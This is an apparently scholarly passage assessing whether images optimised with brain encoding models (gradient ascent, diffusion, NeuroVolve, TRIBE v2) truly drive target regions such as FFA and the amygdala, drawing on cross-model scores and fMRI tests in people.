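With gradient ascent, the score of images made with Gaussian models falls by half when Attention models score them. Part of that fall may come from a difference in scale, since Attention models give only 7.59 even to images made with Attention models, so it is safer to compare scores from the same kind of model. Images made with Gaussian models reach 73% of the score of images made with Attention models when Attention models score both, while images made with Attention models reach only 39% of the score of images made with Gaussian models when Gaussian models score both. In both cases, a good part of an image's advantage is specific to the kind of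 model that produced it.

Diffusion images scored 19% and 24% higher than gradient-ascent images when scored with the other kind of model. Even so, Bladon and Bent avoided such generators because a face in the image might come from the generator instead of the brain model.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not test the images on animals and measured only the target neuron's response. The selectivity ratio also depends on the background. Suppose a second model gave Bladon and Bent's FFA image a target activation of 0.17, half the original value, and a background of 0.05 instead of 0.006. The ratio would fall from 55 to 3.4, mostly because of the small increase in the background.

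*NeuroVolve* uses one encoding model to guide the optimisation and another, based on different image features, to score the finished images. For images that targeted one visual region, the second model's predictions generally rose along with the first's. In the amygdala experiment, however, the second model was also used to decide when to stop the optimisation and which of five versions of each image to keep, so its high predictions for those images were not an independent test, and only the scans could provide one. Two models trained on recordings from the same people may also share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a brain response.

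### Responses measured in people

There is good evidence that TRIBE v2 predicts regional preferences for ordinary pictures. When d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated standard brain-mapping experiments, the predicted maps correlated significantly with maps measured in people across 360 cortical areas. In a separate set of film recordings, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.4 with the group's average response, roughly twice the figure for a typical participant's own scan. These experiments did not test optimised images, which are unlike the pictures and films they used.

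Gu and colleagues tested optimised images for three brain regions, FFA1 (one part of FFA), a body area and a word area. They trained encoding models on scans of eight people and averaged the predictions. For each region, they selected 40 photographs with the highest predicted response and 40 with a roughly average one from a pool of 72,000, and generated 40 synthetic images of each kind. They then showed all 480 images to six new people in a scanner.

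Both photographs and synthetic images with a high predicted response produced stronger responses in their target regions than average ones did. The synthetic images did not significantly outperform the best photographs in FFA1 or the body area, and they did worse in the word area, probably because the generator could not produce readable text. These results therefore show no equivalent of the fourfold advantage in TRIBE v2. The comparison isn't exact, since Gu and colleagues used a different model and a generator set to favour realistic images, and compared the synthetic images with the best photographs instead of a single one.

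In a second session, Gu and colleagues built a personal model for each participant and made new images for that person's FFA1. Participants saw 128 images, including some made for themselves and some made for the others. In three face areas other than FFA1, synthetic images made for the viewer produced significantly more activity than those made for other people, but the difference in FFA1 was not significant. If the method were specific to FFA1, the personal images should have had their clearest advantage there. The researchers had not tried to suppress other regions, and they suggest doing so to make the images more specific.

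The amygdala experiment in *NeuroVolve* gave similar results. Images optimised for a high response produced more amygdala activity than the neutral photographs they started from, but no more than the best natural photographs. Images optimised for a low response did not produce significantly less activity than the neutral ones.

In the same experiment, the optimised images had a side effect that matters for specificity. They produced more activity in V4 than natural photographs chosen for the same purpose, whether the aim was to raise or lower the amygdala's response. Because the effect appeared in both cases, the intended amygdala response can't explain it. The bright colours and textures of the generated images are a likelier cause.

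Bladon and Bent list showing their images to people as future work, and nobody has yet reported doing so. A suitable test would locate each participant's FFA and other regions in a separate scan, then measure the responses of all these regions while the person viewed images made for each region and ordinary photographs of faces. Shinkle and Lescroart did something close to this for five regions, and Walker and colleagues did so for single neurons in mice. V4 would be particularly important to measure because it is one of the regions that the FFA image excites most in the model. Its response in a person could be even higher if the image's artificial texture excites it as the *NeuroVolve* images did.
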